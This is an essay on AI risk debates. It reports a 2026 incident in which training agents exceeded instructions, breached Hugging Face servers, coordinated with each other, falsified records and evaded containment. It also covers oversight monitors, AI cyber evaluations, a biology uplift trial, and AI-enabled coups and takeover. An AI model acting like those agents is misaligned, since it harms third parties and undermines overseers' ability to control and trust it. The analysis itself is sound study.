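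The problem extends beyond two companies. Wijk and colleagues cite a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute that other developers' agents also improvised message boards during cyber tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has looked at unexplained edits to Wikipedia's practice pages that seem to have begun on 12 May, the date of the first message OpenAI found its agents leaving for one another. He suspects that a group of AI agents in training made the edits, though he calls this only his best guess.

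### Accidents or aims

Exploding boilers on American steamboats killed well over a thousand people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Builders used bad iron, and crews weighed down the safety valves to get more speed. In 1852 Congress required inspectors to test boilers and limit their pressure. Boilers have no goals of their own, so the law did not have to account for any.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the Hugging Face breach as a "normal accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complicated systems will produce some accidents however well people manage them. The essay compares the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself far too often, and within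 hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The United States responded by founding an emergency team for computer security, but a working international system of such teams took more than 15 years to build.

Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* also blames poor engineering. A model can act in the world only through the tools its developer connects to it, and Haldar points out that OpenAI broke a basic security rule by letting agents alter records of their own actions.

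Others see a loss of control. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the breach as the first known case in which a company's AI systems, without orders, did something that would be a serious felony for a person. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating AI models were known for six months earlier, such as editing a test so that they would pass it, the breach feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

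The best evidence that this was an engineering failure comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computers during ExploitGym, then gave the model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This change could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded them. If a model learns to cheat because its training rewards cheating, its developer introduced the fault, even if unintentionally.

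But some of what the agents did is hard to describe as a malfunction. Many recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the marking. A system that was merely trying too hard at its task would not do that. OpenAI suspects these habits spread from training that taught models to work in teams. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records the investigators read, although all the examples they found were small experiments.

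The agents' restraint was inconsistent. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to his data. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

However, the investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to the marking program. There is also no evidence that the agents had any goal unrelated to the test, apart from a general willingness to help the group. People had made many of the important choices in advance, as with the mobilisation plans of 1914. OpenAI set impossible tasks, let supposedly separate agents share a server and left its monitors off.

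Based on the evidence, I think people supplied the aim, training distorted it, and the agents chose the methods and some of the intermediate goals.

The agents still differ from steam in a boiler, which presses equally on every rivet and doesn't adapt when an engineer strengthens a plate. The agents looked for weak points and told one another where they were. When OpenAI rebuilt its server on 8 July, they were back on the internet the same day.

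OpenAI could further separate the two explanations by giving the same models tasks they can solve, or by telling them plainly that they may give up. If the pressure of impossible tasks caused the behaviour, the behaviour should then almost disappear. If agents still collected passwords after finishing their work, or hid things from people when hiding did nothing for their score, that would suggest they have aims of their own. OpenAI's result with the ChatGPT software is a start, but the company changed several things at once, and nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the experiment.

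The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should also establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the investigation.

### Research without researchers

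To develop its own successor, an AI system would have to choose what to investigate, run the experiments and judge the results. Most evidence that AI speeds up AI research concerns systems that do less than this. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, for example, came mostly from AI assisting researchers, who still directed the work.

No person told the Hugging Face agents what to do for almost five days, which made their work an accidental test of research without direction. They organised themselves surprisingly well. One agent with a large computing budget became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had done work that could be traced to this coordinator. The agents divided up problems, checked one another's results and passed on their notes before their runs ended. By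 pooling what they learned, they discovered part of the command that started the marking program. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done this.

The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. When some of their machines restarted unexpectedly, agents predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data and were wrong. Worse, the agents based the whole project on a check that didn't exist. A human researcher would probably have asked how the marking worked before hundreds of colleagues spent days trying to defeat it. This fits METR's finding that models do worse when success is a matter of judgement.

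The investigation itself is another measure of how much AI can do without people. Many of the records were millions of words long, so the three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of them, using free computing worth about $400,000. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of records in another. When an agent gave a malicious software change an innocent label, the model also failed to make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

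The investigators think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have done the work in six days without AI. They also had no good way to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was being honest. It accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about the rest. A company that used AI to develop and test its next model would have the same problem on a larger scale.

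### The limits that remain

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that even an AI system that improves itself will run into external limits. For example, suppose a research project takes ten months. People spend six of them writing code and analysing results, and four waiting while computers train and test models. If AI makes the six months of work ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 months, which is a little over twice as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take four months.

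That would help explain why some Anthropic employees reported a far larger speed-up than METR found in the company's models. But an AI system could also shorten the four-month wait by choosing better experiments or finding a cheaper way to train models. External limits slow self-improvement at any given time, but they don't limit it permanently.

The Hugging Face breach shows that some limits on AI agents are firmer than others. The agents got past the software OpenAI had used to restrict what they could reach, and ran programs on computers that another company's customer had rented. But they could not make chips or electricity, and each agent stopped when its run ended. OpenAI afterwards locked the main model away, paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run. People could still halt the work, but they did not start to do so until eight days after the attack on Hugging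 Face began.

The delay matters more in the future that Cotra fears. She expects that within six months of her August essay, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. If the company then handed more and more of its work to AI, she thinks the agents could gradually take control of how it develops new models. For much of that time, the agents would still need people to supply chips and electricity. People could refuse only if they knew what was happening, and these agents had already experimented with falsifying their records.

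Much therefore depends on whether people watch AI systems closely enough. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect in their essay that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. OpenAI has moved in that direction. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. People would then decide in advance when agents must stop, much as an engineer sets the pressure at which a boiler's safety valve opens.

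## Whether misuse calls for restriction or for stronger defences

An AI system that follows its instructions perfectly is still dangerous if a criminal gives the instructions. Governments can limit who obtains a dangerous capability (nonproliferation) or prepare people to withstand attacks and recover from them (resilience). They did both against car bombs, restricting explosive ingredients and setting buildings farther back from the road.

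Nonproliferation requires a chokepoint, something that everyone who wants the capability must have and only a few suppliers can provide. Resilience depends on having enough time to build defences and somebody willing to pay for them. AI may not meet either set of conditions well.

### The exchange of May 2026

Thompson (2026) accepts much of the normal-technology view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Earlier technologies also produced financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and years of poor safety before regulation caught up. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American unemployment was still below 5 percent.

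Thompson is much less confident about security. If AI systems begin to build better ones, they might quickly gain dangerous abilities in many fields, and the first country to reach that point could gain a lasting advantage. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also argues that AI's risks can surprise even its developers. He concludes that AI is abnormal. He could understand a government that treated it as normal and let the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treated it as abnormal and stopped companies from selling products the government considered too dangerous.

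In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of making law. Such a measure can still be right, but it needs a better justification than an ordinary one. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

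Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to nonproliferation is that AI has no good chokepoint, as nuclear weapons do in enriched uranium. The methods for building AI are well known, and many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan think these are only months behind the best closed models. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

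Advanced chips are a partial exception. Few companies can make them, and training the most capable model requires a great many. But running a downloaded model requires far fewer, so export controls can delay a rival government much more easily than they can stop a criminal.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Thompson that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in danger, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Thompson's conclusion implies that the government should keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the abilities of such products to become widely available within months regardless, and want to use those months to strengthen defences.

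Kapoor and Narayanan's plan depends on federal action on resilience, which they admit has been underwhelming. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities would have to act on warnings. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly describes resilience as work for individuals, firms and local governments as well as national ones. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, which Kapoor and Narayanan think is why restriction is tempting. Even if they are right that restrictions won't last, it doesn't follow that anyone will build the defences in time.

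### Why more effort can help attackers first

An example based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws shows why attackers can benefit at first and defenders later as both sides put in more effort.

Imagine a program with ten flaws that nobody has found. An attacker and a defender each search for them, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. The expected number of useful flaws is therefore the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed.

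| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Useful flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each put little effort into searching software for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker keeps finding ones the defender has already fixed. The same happens in an invasion, where a small defending army leaves gaps along a border but a large enough one can cover all of it.

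The result depends on whether the defender's effort grows with the attacker's. If AI raises the attacker's effort from one unit to nine and a hospital's effort stays at one, the attacker can expect 8.1 useful flaws instead of 0.9. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated security, argues that growing investment can favour defence only if defenders themselves invest.

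Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but software companies add them with almost every update. In the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that the two sides search independently, however, may be too pessimistic. An attacker and a defender who use the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

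Some kinds of attack may never reach the stage that favours defence. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and nine in ten interceptors hit, one missile gets through when there are ten of each, and ten get through when there are a hundred of each. The ship can't easily solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, so their model doesn't settle whether these are more like attacks on software or more like missile attacks.

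### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

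A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

The simulated networks were much easier to attack than a well-run company's. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but isn't sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Many schools and clinics probably have networks closer to the simulated ones.

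AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't say by how much. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

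These results support both sides of the May exchange. Thompson can point out that in two years the best models went from barely completing beginners' exercises to taking over a simulated network. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that AISI recommends ordinary precautions, such as installing security updates, controlling who has access and keeping good records. But if open-weight models are only a few months behind, a hospital that sets its budget once a year may not have paid for those precautions before criminals can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

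### Releasing a model to defenders first

Thompson noted in April 2026 that AI companies, which had raced to release new models to customers, had suddenly become very cautious. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes Glasswing as a testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, through a programme called Daybreak.

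This combines the two policies, since the restriction is meant to give defenders time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, this would let the defender search with the better tool while the attacker still uses the old one. If the defender can find and fix nine of the ten flaws in that time, the attacker gains little when he gets the better tool.

However, Glasswing's publicly named partners were a small group of American corporations, already among the best defended organisations in the world. They can protect many other people by fixing widely used software, but they can't install the fixes in a clinic in Leeds. The US government also became involved in deciding who should get Mythos. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim warned that the government would face more such decisions and couldn't "keep making it up as it goes along".

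Restrictions on access can also fail. Zvi's *AI #165* lists a report that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic can cut off intruders who use a model on computers it controls, but it could not stop someone from running a stolen copy elsewhere.

Restrictions can shut out defenders too. In June 2026, US export controls led to the withdrawal of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later it was still unavailable even to American customers, according to *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also warns that if developers can't tell what the government will allow, they may fall behind Chinese laboratories without anyone deciding that slowing down was worthwhile.

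### Novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on AI and biological weapons tested whether AI could help beginners do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

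AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The AI models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such mistakes.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI making success anything from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

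The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. Among people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they typically succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

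The trial is also out of date, because it ended in August 2025 and GPT-5 became available to participants only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using AI. The trial provides little evidence about someone with a biology degree, who could spot more of the AI's errors. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials, which could be among the hardest steps for a terrorist.

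Forecasts are more alarming than the trial. Axios describes a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm at 12 percent by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. But the survey counted either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can do that much damage. Experts have also forecast poorly on this question so far. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27 percent of the participants with AI to succeed, about five times as many as did. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, nobody has yet carried out a large biological attack with AI, so informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

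### Whether defenders gain equally from copying

The first leak of an AI model that can take over networks would be far more serious than the first theft of a fast car. The Bonnot gang could use their stolen car to rob only one bank at a time, and once the police had seized it, nobody else could use it. If such a model became available to download, a thousand people could use it on the same night, and arresting one of them would not stop the others.

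Defenders can copy their work too, as when a software company writes one fix for a flaw and sends it to millions of computers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its land mines, since outsiders can teach it little about them.

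Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that have for years found software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs, much faster than any person could. Anyone can download one, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems and can search them more thoroughly. This is good evidence that a powerful tool for finding flaws doesn't have to stay secret. But a fuzzer only finds flaws, and someone still has to plan and carry out the attack. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview did all of this itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers had a great advantage for a time in the internet's early years. In February 2000, for example, a 15-year-old Canadian knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline.

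Defenders gain most when they don't have to rely on the victim to do anything. A large email provider, for example, can improve its filter once and immediately protect all its customers from phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training AI models to refuse won't stop phishing, because a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief. Defenders gain least with equipment such as a hospital scanner that runs on an old operating system. The manufacturer may have stopped issuing fixes and the hospital may be unable to afford a new scanner, in which case finding another flaw helps only the attacker.

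Defence is harder in biology because a cure can't be copied as easily as a computer file. Defenders have to invent a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very good AI model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers.

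An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make and release a biological virus, and can't just copy it like a file. Many people who want synthetic DNA have to order it from a company. Kapoor and Narayanan want these companies to screen orders and governments to track dangerous materials, which they call resilience. But stopping people from buying dangerous DNA is also nonproliferation, because it limits who can obtain a capability. It has a better chance of working than a ban on AI models because a company has to make and ship the DNA.

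*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that governments should focus more on helping defenders than on whether attackers or defenders are ahead. In software, that means limiting the release of the most dangerous models for a few months and paying for hospitals and schools to strengthen their defences in that time. In biology, a few months is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines, so there is a stronger case for longer restrictions. These would apply first to DNA and other materials, and also to AI models if a trial with newer models shows that they give beginners substantial help.

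## Whether states will still need people's cooperation

A ruler who wants to tax, police or fight people needs other people to do the work. The telegraph carried a ministry's orders across a continent in minutes, but operators had to send them and officials had to act on them. Trains moved armies only if drivers and signalmen came to work. Both technologies extended the state's reach but also made the state depend on thousands of people who could refuse to cooperate.

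AI might remove people's ability to check a government by refusing to cooperate. If AI could do the work of clerks, informers and soldiers, a government could control people without persuading many others to help. How much people would lose depends partly on how often refusal has stopped a government.

### When railway workers refused

In July 1877 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut its workers' pay by 10 percent. Workers at Martinsburg, West Virginia, uncoupled the locomotives and stopped freight trains from leaving, and the strike soon spread across much of the country. State governors called out their militias, but many militiamen came from the same towns as the strikers and would not act against them. In Pittsburgh the authorities brought in militia from Philadelphia instead, and these troops shot and killed about twenty people. A furious crowd then burned more than a hundred locomotives.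 President Rutherford Hayes sent in the regular army, whose soldiers had no ties to the towns, and the trains were running again within weeks.

In 1894 the American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars, because the Pullman company had cut wages without lowering the rents in its company town. About 250,000 workers in 27 states took part. The railways hired replacements, and a federal court ordered the union to stop obstructing the mail and interstate trade. President Grover Cleveland sent soldiers to Chicago against the wishes of the governor of Illinois. The strike collapsed in July, and the union's leader, Eugene Debs, went to prison.

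The Russian strike of October 1905 achieved much more. It began on the railway from Moscow to Kazan and within about ten days had stopped nearly the whole rail network. Factory workers, telegraph operators and bank clerks joined in, and ministers had to take a steamer to reach Tsar Nicholas II at his palace outside St Petersburg. Much of the army was still in Manchuria after losing a war with Japan. The tsar considered a military dictatorship, but the grand duke he had in mind refused to lead it. On 30 October the tsar promised civil liberties and an elected parliament that could block new laws.

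Nicholas took much of this back once he had reliable troops. When workers in Moscow revolted in December, soldiers kept the railway from St Petersburg open, and a Guards regiment came by train and crushed the revolt. He dissolved the first parliament after ten weeks.

The American strikers failed because their government had soldiers who would obey and the companies could find other men to run the trains. In Russia so many people stopped work at once that nobody could replace them, and the tsar had too few dependable soldiers nearby to force them back to work. AI could weaken strikes by doing the work of both the strikers and the soldiers.

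Officials can also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank would not pay him. He gave up after four days. But disobedience had also helped him take power, because senior army commanders had refused to fire on fellow soldiers.

### The Stasi's staff and informers

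Surveillance also takes a lot of labour, and few states have devoted as much to it as East Germany. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators (informers), according to the Stasi Records Archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989 and a population of 16 million. That is about one employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85, though some informers lived in West Germany.

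Informers looked for anything the state considered dangerous. According to Stasi-Mediathek, this could be political activity or just an opinion expressed in private. Occasionally the Stasi told them to influence particular people. The full-time staff recruited and directed the informers, tapped telephones, opened letters, kept files and questioned prisoners.

Telephone tapping illustrates how much labour AI could save. Suppose a million telephones each carry half an hour of conversation a day. One person working an eight-hour shift can listen to 16 of them, so the Stasi would have needed 62,500 people on duty every day to hear every call, more than two-thirds of its full-time staff. Software can now transcribe calls and pick out those that mention a protest, leaving people to check a small share of the results.

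| Stasi task | What AI could take over |
|---|---|
| Listening to calls and reading messages | Nearly all of it |
| Keeping files and finding links between people | Nearly all of it |
| Reporting private conversations | Those within reach of a phone or microphone |
| Winning a dissident's trust | Online, but not in person |
| Arresting people and guarding prisons | Little, without much better robots |

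Many of the conversations that informers reported took place in kitchens and churches. Many kitchens now have a phone in them, so the police may be able to hear some of these conversations without a friend reporting them. But people who suspect this can leave their phones outside, in which case the police would again need an informer.

Better surveillance probably wouldn't have saved East Germany's government. In autumn 1989 the Stasi was near its peak size and had informers throughout the opposition. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Some militiamen had refused to turn out, local officials couldn't get a clear order from Berlin, and nobody opened fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An AI system that read every letter would have given the leadership little new information, but armed robots that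 fired when ordered might have changed the outcome.

### A coup without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen if AI replaced the people who use force. They have in mind AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the AI of 2025.

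They describe three ways such AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into one generation of systems, which would pass it on to the next, until these loyal systems controlled the army's weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack military robots or plan a campaign against their opponents.

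Someone could seize power without automating the whole army, because a small force can succeed if it keeps the other soldiers from intervening. In 1967 a force of 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

Davidson and colleagues also cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped provoke a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If Nixon had been able to give the order to an obedient AI system, there would have been no resignations to alarm the public.

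Armies now design AI weapons to follow instructions and rely on human operators to judge whether an order is lawful. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want fully autonomous weapons to refuse some orders, even ones a military leader insists are legal. Generals will have good reason to distrust such weapons, particularly after the Hugging Face breach. Davidson and colleagues also make a proposal that depends less on a machine's judgement, in which governments would buy military AI from several companies and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup.

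Secret loyalties are the most speculative of the three routes, because they require deception that inspections fail to detect. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the deceptions that researchers had trained into AI models were basic and easy to discover. Personal obedience is a more immediate concern because it requires no deception. A president who is also commander-in-chief can openly ask for weapons that follow his orders, and during a war many people would probably agree to this.

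### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose their influence over the state without anybody plotting against them. Governments have built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even dictators need people to staff their police. Elections are the most visible way citizens influence a government, but the government's need for their work and obedience may matter more.

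If AI did most of the work in an economy, the government could collect most of its taxes from the companies that ran the AI. Robots and automated surveillance could reduce its need for police and soldiers, and AI systems might write laws too complicated for people to follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push governments in this direction, since a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind its rivals. Services might improve and crime might fall, so citizens could welcome each change. By the time they wanted to object, the government might no longer need anything they could withhold.

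The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite and take less notice of everyone else. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over time and found that oil generally didn't make them less democratic. Other researchers find that it did from the 1970s onwards, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

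A ruler who relies on oil revenue still needs workers. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, exports almost stopped, and the shah fled the country the following January. He had depended relatively little on taxpayers, but he needed the tens of thousands of people who worked in the oil industry.

States have also needed fewer soldiers since about 1970, when the mass armies that railways had helped to create began shrinking. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Western governments didn't take away the vote. That is reassuring, but those governments still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes. AI could reduce the need for soldiers, workers and individual taxpayers at the same time, and there is no historical case of all three happening together.

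*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped early, people could keep a good deal of influence. For example, if AI could do only four-fifths of a government's work, the people who did the rest could still bring the government to a halt.

### An overmighty state or a powerless one

AI could also make a state too weak to govern. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the idea of a "narrow corridor" from economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free society stays in the corridor as long as the state and the rest of society are each strong enough to restrain the other. A state that becomes too strong is despotic, and one that becomes too weak can't protect people from one another. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*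 (2026) lists China and Iran as examples of despotism and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of a state that is too weak.

AI could make the state too powerful by making it cheap to enforce every law all the time. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Many human drivers do the same, and police officers often choose to ignore it. But the software made every such offence visible to regulators.

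Full enforcement might expose bad laws, but it could also make them harder to change. British drivers ignored the old 20-mile-an-hour limit until Parliament dropped it, which they could not have done if each offence had led to a fine. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns of this obstacle to reform, and adds that automated enforcement would give great power to whoever controls the AI, whether a company or an authoritarian government.

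The same technology could make the state powerless. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use AI to create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for officials to untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than any government agency could track. If companies then protected people and settled their disputes better than the government did, people would have less reason to accept its authority.

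So far, governments mostly use AI to gather and analyse information for officials. The US government had listed more than 1,000 uses of AI by the time Bullock and colleagues wrote, but they found no agents that completed varied and complex tasks on their own. They also cite a trial in which AI correctly identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure.

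Both dangers could arise at once in different places. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes how Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks in June 2025 and used AI to help the drones hit bombers at distant bases. The essay predicts that rebels and terrorists will adopt similar methods. Weak states might lose control of territory, while strong ones would watch their citizens much more closely. This is possible, but Ukraine has a large intelligence service and planned the attack for more than a year, so its success is weak evidence about what a small group could do.

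### The printing press and the English Civil War

Samuel Hammond, an economist and one of Bullock's co-authors, set out an intermediate position in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays. He regards AI as a familiar kind of information technology, but expects widespread access to it to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He argues that institutions depend on how hard it is to find information, reach agreements and check that people keep them, and that when this changes enough, institutions no longer suit the conditions they operate in.

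Hammond uses taxis as an example. Cities licensed taxis partly because passengers couldn't tell whether a stranger was a good driver. Apps such as Uber made it easy to collect passengers' ratings, so private companies took over much of the checking. Hammond expects AI to cause a similar shift in many other public services. But New York still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 it limited the number of cars, so easier private monitoring doesn't necessarily replace government regulation.

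The best evidence for Hammond's mechanism comes from railways and telegraphs. The Foundation for American Innovation series cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Using differences in when the networks reached each place, they found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. Hammond thinks AI may instead weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies will adopt it faster than they do and constitutions limit how closely governments may watch people.

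Hammond's most dramatic precedent is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. In the first essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he accepts that the war's immediate causes were complex, but he sees disruptive technological change as an underlying cause. Printing made religious dissenters aware of one another and helped them organise against the Church, while Parliament was challenging the king.

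The timing partly supports this. English printers produced fewer than 1,000 titles in 1640 and about 4,000 in 1642. But much of the increase followed the political crisis instead of causing it. The Scots had rebelled over a new prayer book, and in 1640 Charles I had to call Parliament because he needed money to fight them. The following year Parliament abolished the court that had enforced censorship, and printers published more as a result.

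Comparisons also count against a simple link between printing and civil war. The Wars of the Roses began in 1455, about twenty years before England had a printing press. In the first half of the seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic printed more books per person than England, yet it had no civil war in the 1640s.

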